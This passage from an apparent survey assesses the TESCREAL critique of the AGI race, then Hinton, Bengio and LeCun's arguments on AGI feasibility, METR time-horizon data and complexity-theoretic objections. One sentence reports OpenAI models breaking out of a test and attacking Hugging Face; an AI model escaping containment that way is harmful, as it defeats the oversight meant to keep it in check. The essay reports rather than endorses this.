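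Both had met the people they were writing about. Gebru says she lost her job at Google because of her concerns about language models. Torres spent years among longtermists, who hold that our effects on the far future are one of the most important considerations in ethics, before turning against them. According to a summary of the paper by Anuja Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they worked from the leading figures' own writings, journalists' reports on funding, and histories of eugenics. They make four main claims:

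1. The seven ideologies share people and history, and form a single movement.
2. That movement descends from eugenics.
3. Its beliefs led people to found and fund the AGI laboratories.
4. Nobody can properly test a system for safety if it has no defined task.

### Seven ideologies and the people who hold them

TESCREAL is an acronym of the seven names. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, which is based on the paper, links each ideology to particular people.

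| Ideology | Central idea | People |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to go beyond human limits | Huxley, More, Bostrom, Pearce |
| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and lifespan can grow without limit, helped by free markets | More, Morrow, Bostrom, Yudkowsky |
| Singularitarianism | AI that improves itself will bring about the singularity | Kurzweil, Yudkowsky |
| Cosmism | People will merge with machines, spread to the stars and re-engineer the universe | Goertzel |
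| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, above all about AI | Yudkowsky, Scott Alexander, Tallinn |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good | William MacAskill, Toby Ord, Dustin Moskovitz |
| Longtermism | The far future matters more than almost anything happening today | Bostrom, MacAskill, Ord, Hilary Greaves |

Torres explained in *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a Truthdig conversation with Gebru, that the acronym began as a shorthand. In their draft, they kept having to explain that Bostrom was a transhumanist, had taken part in the Extropian movement, expected the singularity, knew Goertzel well and had helped to found longtermism, and that his institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. They had to do the same for other people, so the movements do overlap, at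 least among their leaders. Cosmism is an exception, since Goertzel is the only person Globaia lists under it, and Gebru had not known what it was until she read his 2007 book on AGI.

The writer Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts that these people have something in common but thinks Torres misdescribes it. Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that anyone who delays it is letting sick children die. They can argue about this only because both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will do more than almost anything else to shape the future, and that our descendants should spread across the stars. A medieval peasant would similarly find Republicans and Democrats much alike, since both believe in elections and the right to criticise rulers. Brennan thinks TESCREAL is a useful name for such shared premises, but that it is a mistake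 to infer that anyone who accepts one of the seven ideas believes all the others. Effective altruists, for instance, may worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman.

Torres partly answers this by describing two camps in the movement, accelerationists and "doomers". Torres says that both imagine people becoming digital, immortal and spread through space, and they differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone first. That is a good reason to group Yudkowsky with Andreessen, but not to include every effective altruist. Gebru herself said in the same conversation that the last three ideologies need not be transhumanist, and the paper acknowledges that many people who work on AGI do not hold these views. The disagreement with Brennan is therefore mostly about how far to generalise from the leaders.

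Even the transhumanists among them disagree about much. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* (2025), an article in an Italian journal of political philosophy, calls transhumanism "distinctly schismatic" and notes that Bostrom and Kurzweil contradict some of Max More's core principles. R. U. Sirius, a self-described longtime associate of transhumanism, writes in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?* that his attitude to its more earnest believers has always been "are you for real?"

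James Hughes and Eli Sennesh objected more strongly in the essay "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL", and returned to the subject on a podcast, Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025). Hughes runs IEET, the think tank Bostrom co-founded, so he was defending his own movement. He and Sennesh accuse the critics of linking people and institutions until a loose set of philosophies looks like the project of a reactionary elite. They point out that each philosophy has a progressive wing, and they want a left-wing futurism that would correct its faults and use new technology to free people.

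The charge of conspiracy thinking is unfair to the paper's evidence on membership and money, which consists of conferences, grants and publications that anyone can look up. The left-wing transhumanists are a bigger problem for Gebru and Torres's argument. If people can want longer lives and better minds while distrusting billionaires and their laboratories, transhumanism does not by itself lead to a race between companies.

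### The descent from eugenics

Francis Galton coined "eugenics" in 1883 for the project of improving the human stock. The "fit" were to have more children and the "unfit" fewer. California began sterilising people by force in 1909, continued until 1979, and gave Nazi Germany a model for its own programme. Gebru and Torres call this the first wave of eugenics. A second wave followed once genetic engineering made it conceivable to change people within a single generation instead of breeding them selectively over many.

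Julian Huxley connects transhumanism to the first wave of eugenics. He was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, shortly after he published the essay that popularised the word "transhumanism". He expected humanity to transcend itself partly by controlling heredity. Torres says transhumanism is uncontroversially a form of "liberal eugenics", which leaves the choice to individuals instead of the state. Defenders of liberal eugenics consider that difference decisive. Torres doubts the difference would last, because a liberal programme might restrict people's freedom in practice.

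Gebru and Torres also argue that the old prejudices survived. In 1996 leading members of the Extropians' mailing list ranked races by intelligence, and others worried that the press would call them neo-Nazis. Several prominent longtermists have approvingly cited Charles Murray, whose work on race and intelligence Gebru and Torres regard as scientific racism. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, described an internal scoring system that deducted points from a candidate with an IQ of 100 and awarded points only for an IQ above 120. *Whose Safety?* (2026) builds on this part of the paper and argues that the humanity that AI safety researchers hope to save does not really include Black people and other marginalised groups.

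This is serious evidence about the people who wrote and did these things, but it does not settle whether their other ideas are wrong. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the same method to the critics and traces their talk of end-time beliefs to Christian theology of the early and middle twentieth century. Almost any idea has some embarrassing origins, so these are a reason to look for inherited faults, but critics still have to find them.

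The genealogy also fits transhumanism better than it fits AGI. Turing's paper and the Dartmouth proposal both predate Huxley's essay, and neither proposes to improve people. Gebru replies that other writers have found eugenicist undertones in the field as far back as McCarthy, but undertones are a much weaker connection than the "direct link" she sees in Goertzel's books.

The word "general" is a better link between eugenics and AGI. IQ tests are supposed to measure general intelligence, and Gebru and Torres trace the preoccupation with IQ to the first eugenicists. Contributors to Goertzel's 2007 book wrote that general intelligence was an unpopular subject, partly because of the controversy over *The Bell Curve*, which Murray co-wrote. Legg and Hutter's equation puts every agent on a single scale, as an IQ test does for people. But they did not know where humans would fall on it, and Google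 DeepMind now proposes to score each faculty separately.

### What the money bought

Torres wrote in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that the seven ideologies are "a central reason" why OpenAI and Google DeepMind are trying to build AGI. Torres's later article for an Oxford reference work, *TESCREAL*, goes further and concludes that the race "emerged to fulfill the cosmic mission of realizing utopia". Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever* (2025) also treats the AI companies' plans, along with empires in space, as part of a wider crusade. The astronomer Milan Ćirković (2026) reviewed Becker's book in *The penalty of Adams*, together with a book on people who would welcome a world without humans, and objected to a "false symmetry between transhumanism and antihumanism".

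Much of the evidence for this causal claim concerns money, and Anthropic is the strongest case. It raised $704 million within about a year of its founding, and $500 million of that, or 71 per cent, came from Sam Bankman-Fried's companies. Bankman-Fried had set out to get rich so he could give the money to effective altruist causes. Tallinn and Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic.

The case is weaker for OpenAI. Musk, Thiel, Altman and others pledged $1 billion when it started, but Musk actually gave about $38 million. Open Philanthropy, the main effective altruist funder, granted it $30 million in 2017. Microsoft reportedly invested $10 billion in 2023, more than 300 times as much as that grant, and nobody has suggested that it did so in pursuit of immortality.

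Thiel was DeepMind's first major investor, but Jaan Tallinn's part in funding it has been overstated. In a comment on the forum post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, Tallinn explained that he had missed the first round and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company. Gebru also places DeepMind's founders in the bundle, "especially Shane Legg", although Legg was the only one of the three who came from that circle.

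Gebru and Torres estimate that billionaires who share these beliefs have put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle. The contributions for which Globaia gives a figure total about $1.5 billion, two-thirds of it OpenAI's billion-dollar pledge. The purpose of the spending also matters. AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on the social effects of algorithms, reports in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to research on keeping AI aligned with human intentions. The group objects that such spending treats superintelligence as inevitable and crowds out other questions. That may be right, but funding safety research is different from funding the development of AGI.

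Influence on particular people is better evidence than totals. The journalist Keach Hagey (2025) reports that conversations between Thiel and Altman about DeepMind's progress contributed to the idea of OpenAI. Yudkowsky had introduced Thiel to DeepMind's founders, so Yudkowsky's influence reached both laboratories through a few acquaintances.

### An ideology with two conclusions

Torres also explains how longtermism could motivate someone to build AGI. Bostrom estimated that the accessible universe could hold 10⁵⁸ future people, most of them living in computer simulations. Suppose that some action raises the chance of that future by only one in 10⁴⁰. The expected gain is

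10⁵⁸ × 10⁻⁴⁰ = 10¹⁸ people,

which is hundreds of millions of times the 1.3 billion people now living in severe poverty. Torres fears that people who reason like this will excuse almost any harm in the present, as violent utopian movements did in the twentieth century.

Brennan answers that hardly anyone acts on such tiny probabilities. People who give up their careers to work on AI risk generally think the danger is large and will arrive within decades. Philosophers in the movement treat arguments from tiny probabilities as a paradox to solve, and its large funders still support charities that help people alive today. Bankman-Fried's fraud shows that a prominent effective altruist could do great harm, but Brennan points out that the rest of the movement condemned it.

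The calculation also gives no clear reason to hurry. A ten-year delay would only slightly shorten a future lasting billions of years, whereas extinction would eliminate it, so a longtermist should prefer caution unless the delay is itself dangerous. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk, finds that some people use longtermism to criticise the race, while others use it to present AGI as necessary for humanity's future.

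Gebru and Torres reply that utopia and apocalypse are "two sides of the same coin", because fear of a bad AGI makes people want to build a good one first. This accurately describes Altman's reasoning in 2015, but it does not fit Yudkowsky's institute, which has the same fears and campaigns for a halt. Since some people with these fears build AGI and others campaign against it, something else must explain which they do. According to Brennan, Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, and so agrees on this point with Yudkowsky, whom the paper treats as a leading figure in three of the seven ideologies.

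Brennan also accuses Torres of opposing technological progress altogether, quoting a call to "slow down or completely halt" innovation. Torres has said that people can care about future generations, and therefore about the climate and nuclear waste, without being longtermists. Torres could dislike technology and still be right about why others build it, so neither position bears on the historical question of whether transhumanism drives the AGI race.

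### Testing a machine that is meant to do anything

The safety claim does not depend on the paper's other claims. Engineers who build a program to detect one crop disease know what it is for, so they can decide what counts as a failure and check how often it happens. In the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprinted, Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can do this for "undefined systems like 'AGI'".

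Their example is Galactica, a language model that Meta released in 2022 and advertised for tasks such as summarising academic papers and solving mathematical problems. Users soon got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects such as crushed glass, and Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days. The training data for such systems is also too large for people to inspect. LAION-5B, a collection of five billion images, went offline in December 2023 after researchers found child sexual abuse material in it.

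Developers can still test a general system for particular dangers, such as whether it helps people make weapons, but these tests cover only the dangers that somebody has thought of. A test can also fail to contain the system, as happened when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. That incident supports Gebru and Torres's worry, although the test's weak security contributed as much as the lack of a defined task.

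They recommend building "well-scoped" systems, each for a specific job and the people who need it. They report that investors deserted Lesan AI, a start-up that translates Ethiopian languages, in the belief that OpenAI and Meta had made it obsolete, although large models did badly in those languages. AlphaFold is a good example of a well-scoped system, but it came from a company that was trying to build AGI. The pursuit of AGI can therefore draw money away from useful narrow systems and also help to pay for them.

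### Other reasons for the race

Computer scientists had this goal before transhumanists took it up. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, said in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that researchers adopted the term AGI "to try to get back to that original goal" after years of narrow projects such as Deep Blue. This explains why the ambition existed, but not why companies began competing over it when they did.

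The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, emphasises commercial motives. Its 2025 analysis argued that the promise of AGI keeps investment flowing into ever larger models and lets companies justify present costs by pointing to future solutions. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, has defended data centres' energy use by arguing that AI is more likely than people to solve climate change. Warnings of extinction can also help sales, because they make the product sound powerful. The analysis also held that language models can only rearrange what people have already made. That claim has become harder to defend since Astra solved long-standing problems in mathematics.

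Advances in language models are another explanation for the recent interest in AGI, according to Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), who want researchers to stop treating AGI as their guiding goal. By early 2024, everyone else seemed to be "jumping on the bandwagon" that DeepMind and OpenAI had started, according to Fortune (2024).

These explanations are easier to separate if one asks what each laboratory's founders or leaders could have known when they adopted the goal.

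| | Commercial prospects | Technical progress | Transhumanist connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 2010 | Few investors took AGI seriously | Two years before AlexNet's success with images | Legg, and money from Thiel |
| OpenAI, 2015 | A non-profit with no product | AlexNet and DeepMind's Atari program | Bostrom's arguments, and Thiel among the backers |
| Anthropic, 2021 | Microsoft had already invested in OpenAI | Large language models | Tallinn's money, and Amodei's hopes for much longer lives |
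| Meta, 2024 | ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in two months | ChatGPT and its rivals | None in Zuckerberg's stated reasons |

DeepMind was founded before AGI research had brought money or technical success, so neither can explain its founding. Its founders relied on transhumanist contacts for their first large investment, though Hassabis had his own reasons for wanting AGI. Gebru and Torres's account of how the race began is therefore well supported. Their account of what sustains it is much weaker, since Meta joined for reasons that any large company might have had. In AI Now's account, which fits this sequence, companies first used AGI to name their goal and only later as marketing.

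Gebru's explanation of Musk also relies on a motive other than transhumanism. She thinks he warns of an apocalypse whenever a company he cannot control seems to be getting close to AGI, and then starts his own. If so, he wants power over the technology, as people have wanted power over most important inventions.

Founders' writings from before they had investors to please are better evidence of their motives than what they say now. Altman's 2015 essay and emails are good evidence of this kind, and they are about danger and Google, not endless life. Companies with the same aim but no transhumanist connections would also help test the argument. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund, has AGI as its stated aim, but its founder started it in 2023 and may have borrowed the aim from American companies. His views on AGI from before ChatGPT would be more informative.

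An older case avoids the problem of imitation. AI Now recalls that in the 1980s the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which aimed at broad advances in AI. Its backers wanted new weapons and business opportunities, and they feared that Japan would get ahead. The programme failed, but it had received funding before the first issue of *Extropy* appeared.

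## Hinton, Bengio and LeCun on whether AGI is feasible

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for their work on deep learning (LeCun and Manyika, 2026, *Learning Abstractions*). Deep learning trains neural networks with many layers of artificial neurons, and every leading AI system uses it. Like the Pentagon officials behind the Strategic Computing Initiative, the three men took machine intelligence seriously for reasons unrelated to transhumanism. They argue about brains, hardware and learning methods, and none of them bases his case on living longer or leaving the body behind.

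All three think a human-level machine is possible in principle. Hinton and Bengio decided in 2023 that it was much closer than they had believed. LeCun thinks large language models, the method most of the industry has invested in, will never reach human level.

### What changed Hinton's mind

Hinton spent decades on neural networks partly to understand the human mind, and he long assumed that making AI work more like the brain would make it smarter. In May 2023, aged 75, he left Google and announced that he had "suddenly switched" his views. The University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk* gives his two reasons: the rapid advance of language models, and how easily digital systems can be copied and share information.

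Hinton based the first reason on a comparison between GPT-4 and the brain, which Hamilton (2023) reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter*. The brain has about 100 trillion connections between neurons. Hinton estimated that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, had 500 billion to a trillion, or 100 to 200 times fewer, yet knew hundreds of times more than any one person. He suggested that it might have a better learning algorithm than the brain.

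This is suggestive at most. GPT-4 was trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and the brain uses many of its connections for seeing and moving, which GPT-4 hardly had to do. People also learn from much less data. Hinton replied to that last point that a trained model learns new things quickly, much as a professional physicist absorbs a new result faster than a school student.

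His second reason is more original. In an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture*, he described how digital networks pool what they learn:

1. Engineers run many copies of one network on different machines, all with the same weights (the strengths of the connections).
2. Each copy sees different data and works out how it would change its weights to absorb them.
3. The copies exchange these changes, and all of them apply the average.
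4. The copies are identical again, and each has learned from everything that any of them saw.

If 1,000 copies of a model each read 1,000 different documents and share their weight changes, every copy learns from all one million documents. People cannot do this because no two brains are wired the same way, so one person's connection strengths would be useless in another's brain. They have to teach each other through language, and Hinton estimates that a sentence carries about 100 bits. A trillion weights at 16 bits each hold 16 trillion bits, as much as 160 billion such sentences.

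Developers do train large models this way. But Hinton went further in a talk that Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, saying that whenever one copy learns anything, "all the others know it". That is true during training, but not generally true of the copies that talk to the public, whose weights normally stay fixed while they run. The argument also concerns how fast machines can accumulate knowledge, and pooling does not help with anything that none of the copies can learn.

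In the same talk Hinton came close to Moravec's picture of machines as our heirs. He said it was conceivable that humanity was "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence", and pointed out that a digital mind can outlive its hardware, since another machine can run the same weights. "So we've got immortality, but it's not for us," he said. Hinton raised this as a reason for alarm, whereas transhumanists had hoped to become immortal themselves by uploading their minds.

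Hinton's forecasts have changed more than his argument has. According to Analytics India Magazine, in 2023 he cut his estimate of the time to superintelligence from 30–50 years to 5–20. In a 2024 lecture at Oxford, he gave even odds that AI would be smarter than people within 20 years, a more cautious forecast than his 2023 estimate.

By October 2026, Hinton thought regulators might have only one or two years left to prepare if models kept improving quickly and started helping to develop their successors, according to Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026). This was not a forecast of when AGI would arrive. He wants developers of the most advanced models to prove them safe before release, as drug companies must, though he does not expect AI development to stop. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he joined 400 scientists in October 2026 in calling for a global body to contain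 AI, and includes his reply to Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who had attacked his predictions.

Hinton's own use of AI is a small piece of evidence of how much it has improved. He gave a GPT model a 30-year-old idea of his for an algorithm, and within minutes it designed an experiment, ran the code and reported the results, work that would once have taken him a week. He still had to choose the question and interpret the results.

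### Bengio's shorter route to the same view

Bengio had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but by mid-2023 he thought it would most likely take 5 to 20 years. ChatGPT surprised him because he had not expected a machine to converse so convincingly until much later. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and said he would probably not have signed it a year earlier.

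Bengio had argued for years that deep learning was good at fast, intuitive judgement but poor at slow, deliberate reasoning. Once language models had mastered so much of intuitive judgement, he was no longer confident that deliberate reasoning would take decades. Since late 2024, models that work through a problem at length before answering have closed part of that gap. Bengio also accepts Hinton's point that computers can share knowledge far faster than people can.

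In 2025 Bengio and Dan Hendrycks's team published a measure of AGI that compares models with a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent, and GPT-5, released two years later, scored a little under 60. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories, a limitation shared by Hinton's copies, whose weights are fixed.

Bengio's main response has been to look for a safer kind of AI. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit that is developing what he calls a "Scientist AI". It would estimate how likely statements are to be true, but would have no goals of its own and take no actions. The project makes sense only if very capable AI is feasible, and Bengio hopes that such an AI can understand the world without pursuing goals in it.

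### Is any intelligence general?

LeCun objects to the term AGI itself. In December 2025 he said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence", because people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence and humans are highly specialised. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his example of chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they cannot hold enough possible moves in memory.

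Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some extent. But he argued that the brain is roughly a Turing machine, an idealised computer, and that its architecture could in theory learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. On chess, he found it amazing that brains shaped by hunting and gathering had invented the game at all.

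LeCun answered with a calculation. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and he treated each one as simply on or off. A visual task, such as deciding whether there is a cat in view, is then a rule that answers yes or no to every possible pattern of signals. Two fibres have 4 patterns, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. Three fibres have 8 patterns and 2⁸ = 256 rules. A million fibres have

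2^1,000,000 ≈ 10^301,030 patterns, and therefore 2^(10^301,030) rules.

LeCun then counted the rules a brain could carry out. A brain with 10¹⁴ connections, each described by 32 bits, takes 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits to specify. There are therefore at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) different brains, and they can carry out only an extremely small share of the rules.

The arithmetic is correct, but every machine that could fit in the universe fails the same test. Almost all of those rules have no pattern, so each can be stated only by listing its output for all 10^301,030 inputs, and nobody needs a mind that can do that. Hassabis's reply does not establish much either, because a 1980s home computer with unlimited memory could also carry out any computation, and nobody would call it intelligent. LeCun conceded that a person with endless pens and paper could do the same, but hopelessly slowly, and he thought he and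 Hassabis disagreed largely about vocabulary.

He was right about that, but the dispute does not affect whether AGI is feasible. People exist, however specialised they are, and a machine that could do everything they do would meet most definitions of AGI. The two men also agreed more than their tone suggested. A month later in Davos, both said that the language models of the time were not a path to human-level intelligence, according to Fortune (2026).

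### Do errors compound?

LeCun's second argument is aimed directly at language models, and he has used it in lectures since 2023. A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and each choice depends on the tokens before it. Suppose that every token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and that the answer never recovers. The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

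(1 − e)ⁿ.

If each token has a 1 per cent chance of error, the chance that a 100-token answer contains no errors is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. For 1,000 tokens, it is about 1 in 23,000. If LeCun is right, language models should fail at long tasks however well they do at short ones.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures almost exactly this. It pays skilled professionals to do software tasks, records how long they take, and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a task takes a human when the model is predicted to complete it half the time. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found horizons of up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months.

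This growth does not by itself refute LeCun's formula. Under the formula, the number of steps a model completes half the time is roughly 0.69 divided by e, so an error rate of 1 per cent allows 69 steps and a rate of 0.5 per cent allows 138. If steps are proportional to human working time, going from 1 hour to 27 means that the rate of fatal errors fell to a twenty-seventh of its earlier level. That fall contradicts LeCun's conclusion that language models were doomed, which requires error rates to stay high.

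The formula makes two weak assumptions, that errors are independent and that none can be repaired. METR's data count against the first. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR runs each task six times. If every run had an independent 50 per cent chance of success, only about 3 per cent of tasks would show six successes or six failures. For GPT-5, about 67 per cent did. Its failures came mainly from particular tasks it could not do, rather than from slips that could happen on any task. Errors could still be independent within a single task, but the error rate differs between tasks.

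Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found something similar across 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. If AI had a constant 1 per cent chance of a fatal error in each minute of work, its success rate would fall from 98 per cent to 74 per cent over that range. Beyond 30 minutes, however, tasks got steadily harder as they got longer.

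The second assumption fails whenever a model can notice a mistake and go back. If a program takes 100 steps to write, with a 1 per cent chance of error at each, it comes out right 37 per cent of the time without checks. If the model instead works in ten stages of ten steps, tests each stage and redoes any that fails, a stage has about a 90 per cent chance of passing each time and so needs 1.1 attempts on average. Provided the tests catch every error, the program then always comes out right, after an average of about 111 steps. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original paper on time horizons, attributes their growth primarily to greater reliability and "ability to adapt to mistakes", along with better reasoning and use of tools.

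The example depends on having a good test, and much real work has none. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, and METR found that agents do worse when tasks are messier or people judge the work as a whole. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR-style estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. The estimated length of tasks that a model completes 80 per cent of the time was 33 times the length found inside OpenAI and 41 times that found inside Google.

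OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help, as Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports, but failed 75 per cent of the time at complex coding for inference, the software that runs a trained model. The research group Epoch AI gave six models its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

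The 27-hour figure is therefore a poor guide to how long an agent can work unsupervised in an office. The estimated pace of improvement is more reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error in those times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. Compounding errors remain a problem where nobody can check the work along the way, but they have not set the limit on language models that LeCun expected.

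### What text leaves out

LeCun's third and most serious argument is that intelligence consists of predicting the consequences of actions and using those predictions to plan, and that text contains too little of what people and animals learn by seeing and moving.

He supports this with a comparison of quantities. A large language model may learn from 30 trillion words, which would take a person half a million years to read. That is on the order of 10¹⁴ bytes. The Decoder reports LeCun's estimate that a four-year-old has already taken in about the same amount through the eyes. A child of that age has been awake for some 16,000 hours, so the estimate implies about 2 megabytes a second. (The Decoder's figure of 20 megabytes a second would make the total ten times larger.)

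Counting bytes exaggerates the difference in what each has learned, because one moment of vision is nearly identical to the next. LeCun regards this redundancy as an advantage, since a learner can find structure only in data that are partly predictable. But people blind from birth receive no visual data and still become as intelligent as anyone else. They still have touch, hearing and movement, so their case counts against the importance of vision but not of learning from the physical world in general.

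The method that works for text does not transfer directly to video. A language model gives a probability to every token in a fixed vocabulary, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a film. LeCun says that attempts to predict video pixel by pixel have failed for 20 years. He proposes a "world model" that predicts an abstract summary of the scene instead. In a film of a road lined with trees, such a model would predict where the cars will be and ignore the fluttering of individual leaves. A machine could then plan by predicting the outcomes of several possible actions and choosing the best. A network could make its predictions perfect by giving every scene the same summary, so the training has to prevent this.

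In a May 2025 interview quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun said that "just scaling up LLMs" would never produce human-level AI. He has since left Meta to become executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, a new company working on an alternative to scaling LLMs.

Driving gives LeCun's argument mixed support. He often points out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, which is 600 miles of practice at 30 miles an hour. Waymo, Google's sister company, had driven about 20 million miles on public roads, and billions more in simulation, by the time it opened its driverless taxis to the general public in 2020. But its cars work well. By November 2026 they were giving more than half a million rides a week, and Waymo's analysis of over 270 million driverless miles found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers. The same month,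 California barred the cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Most people would have understood that scene at once, even if they had never seen one like it, and LeCun thinks machines lack this kind of understanding.

Waymo's cars show that deep learning can master a physical skill given enough data from cameras and other sensors, but not that text is sufficient. Robots are a better test, because some of their control systems start out as language models. In 2023 Google DeepMind built one, RT-2, from a model trained on text and images from the web. In unfamiliar situations it succeeded 62 per cent of the time, against 32 per cent for a predecessor without that training. What a model learns from the web evidently carries over to physical tasks, although RT-2 also needed recordings of robots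 at work.

LeCun's approach has had a comparable success. In 2025 his colleagues at Meta trained a world model on more than a million hours of video and about 60 hours of robot recordings. The model could direct a robot arm to pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. Neither result is close to a cat's abilities, which LeCun said in December 2025 were still beyond robots.

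The argument is therefore strong against training on text alone, but developers increasingly train their models on images, video and sound as well. The argument also matters less if the definition of AGI leaves out physical tasks, as Google DeepMind's does. LeCun would reply that abstract thought also depends on physical understanding, but language models have since solved long-standing mathematical problems without much of it.

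LeCun called people who expect AGI within a year or two "completely delusional", but his own forecast overlaps with the 5 to 20 years that Hinton and Bengio gave in 2023. He said in October 2024 that human-level AI would take several years, if not a decade, and possibly much longer. His forecast depends on somebody making world models work, while Hinton and Bengio allowed that existing methods might need only a few more improvements.

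## Arguments that AGI is intractable or ill-defined

Some objections to AGI do not depend on how good the latest system is, unlike LeCun's case against language models, which gets stronger or weaker with each new model. A few critics use mathematics to argue that no computer can match a human mind, or that nobody could find the right program in a realistic time. Others think "AGI" is too vague to be a goal.

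The philosopher J. R. Lucas published the best-known impossibility argument in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed it. It starts from Kurt Gödel's theorem of 1931, that any consistent set of mechanical rules for proving statements of arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. Suppose a program M could prove everything that human mathematicians can. Gödel's method then produces a sentence G that is true but that M cannot prove. As Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) presents the argument, people can nevertheless see that G is true, so neither M nor any other program captures human insight. The standard reply is that people can see only that if M is consistent, then G is true, and M can prove that too. To know that G is true, they would have to know that M never contradicts itself, and nobody could be sure of this for a program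 that matched human mathematicians, who make mistakes. Turing had made the related point in 1950 that every machine has questions it cannot answer, but nobody has proved that people are free of such limits.

### Dr. Ingenia's problem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) grant that the mind is an ordinary kind of computation, which Penrose denies, so they accept that AGI is possible in principle. But they argue that nobody can produce it in practice by training a program on examples of human behaviour, and they offer a proof.

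The proof uses complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size n, such as n². It is intractable if every method's step count grows faster than any fixed power of n, as 2ⁿ does. Such growth is a combinatorial explosion of the kind Lighthill described. At n = 100, n² is 10,000 steps, but a machine doing a trillion steps a second would need 40 billion years to complete 2ⁿ steps.

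Dr. Ingenia, a fictional engineer, receives examples of what people do in various situations. Each situation s is a string of n bits, and the examples come from a distribution D, which describes how people behave. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than a set limit, that acts as a person might slightly more often than random guessing would:

Pr[A(s) is in B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set that people might display in situation s. If there are eight possible behaviours and people might display two of them, random guessing succeeds 25 per cent of the time. The required margin above guessing, ε, can be as small as a fixed power of 1/n. If ε is 1/n² and n is 100, a success rate of 25.01 per cent would be enough.

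Dr. Ingenia also has perfect data and can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. A suitable program is certain to exist. Van Rooij and colleagues deliberately made the task this easy, reasoning that if this version is still intractable, the real task must be harder.

They compare it with Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem in which each sample pairs a string of bits with a single 0 or 1. The samples come with a guarantee that either a short, fast program predicts the single bit perfectly from the string, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to tell which. Hirahara (2022) showed in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* that this task is NP-hard, which makes it intractable. A fast solution to an NP-hard problem would also provide a fast way to solve every problem whose answers a computer can check quickly, such as a sudoku of any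 size. Computer scientists widely believe, but have not proved, that no such fast method exists, even one that makes random choices.

The proof then has five steps:

1. Suppose that some learning method solves Dr. Ingenia's problem quickly.
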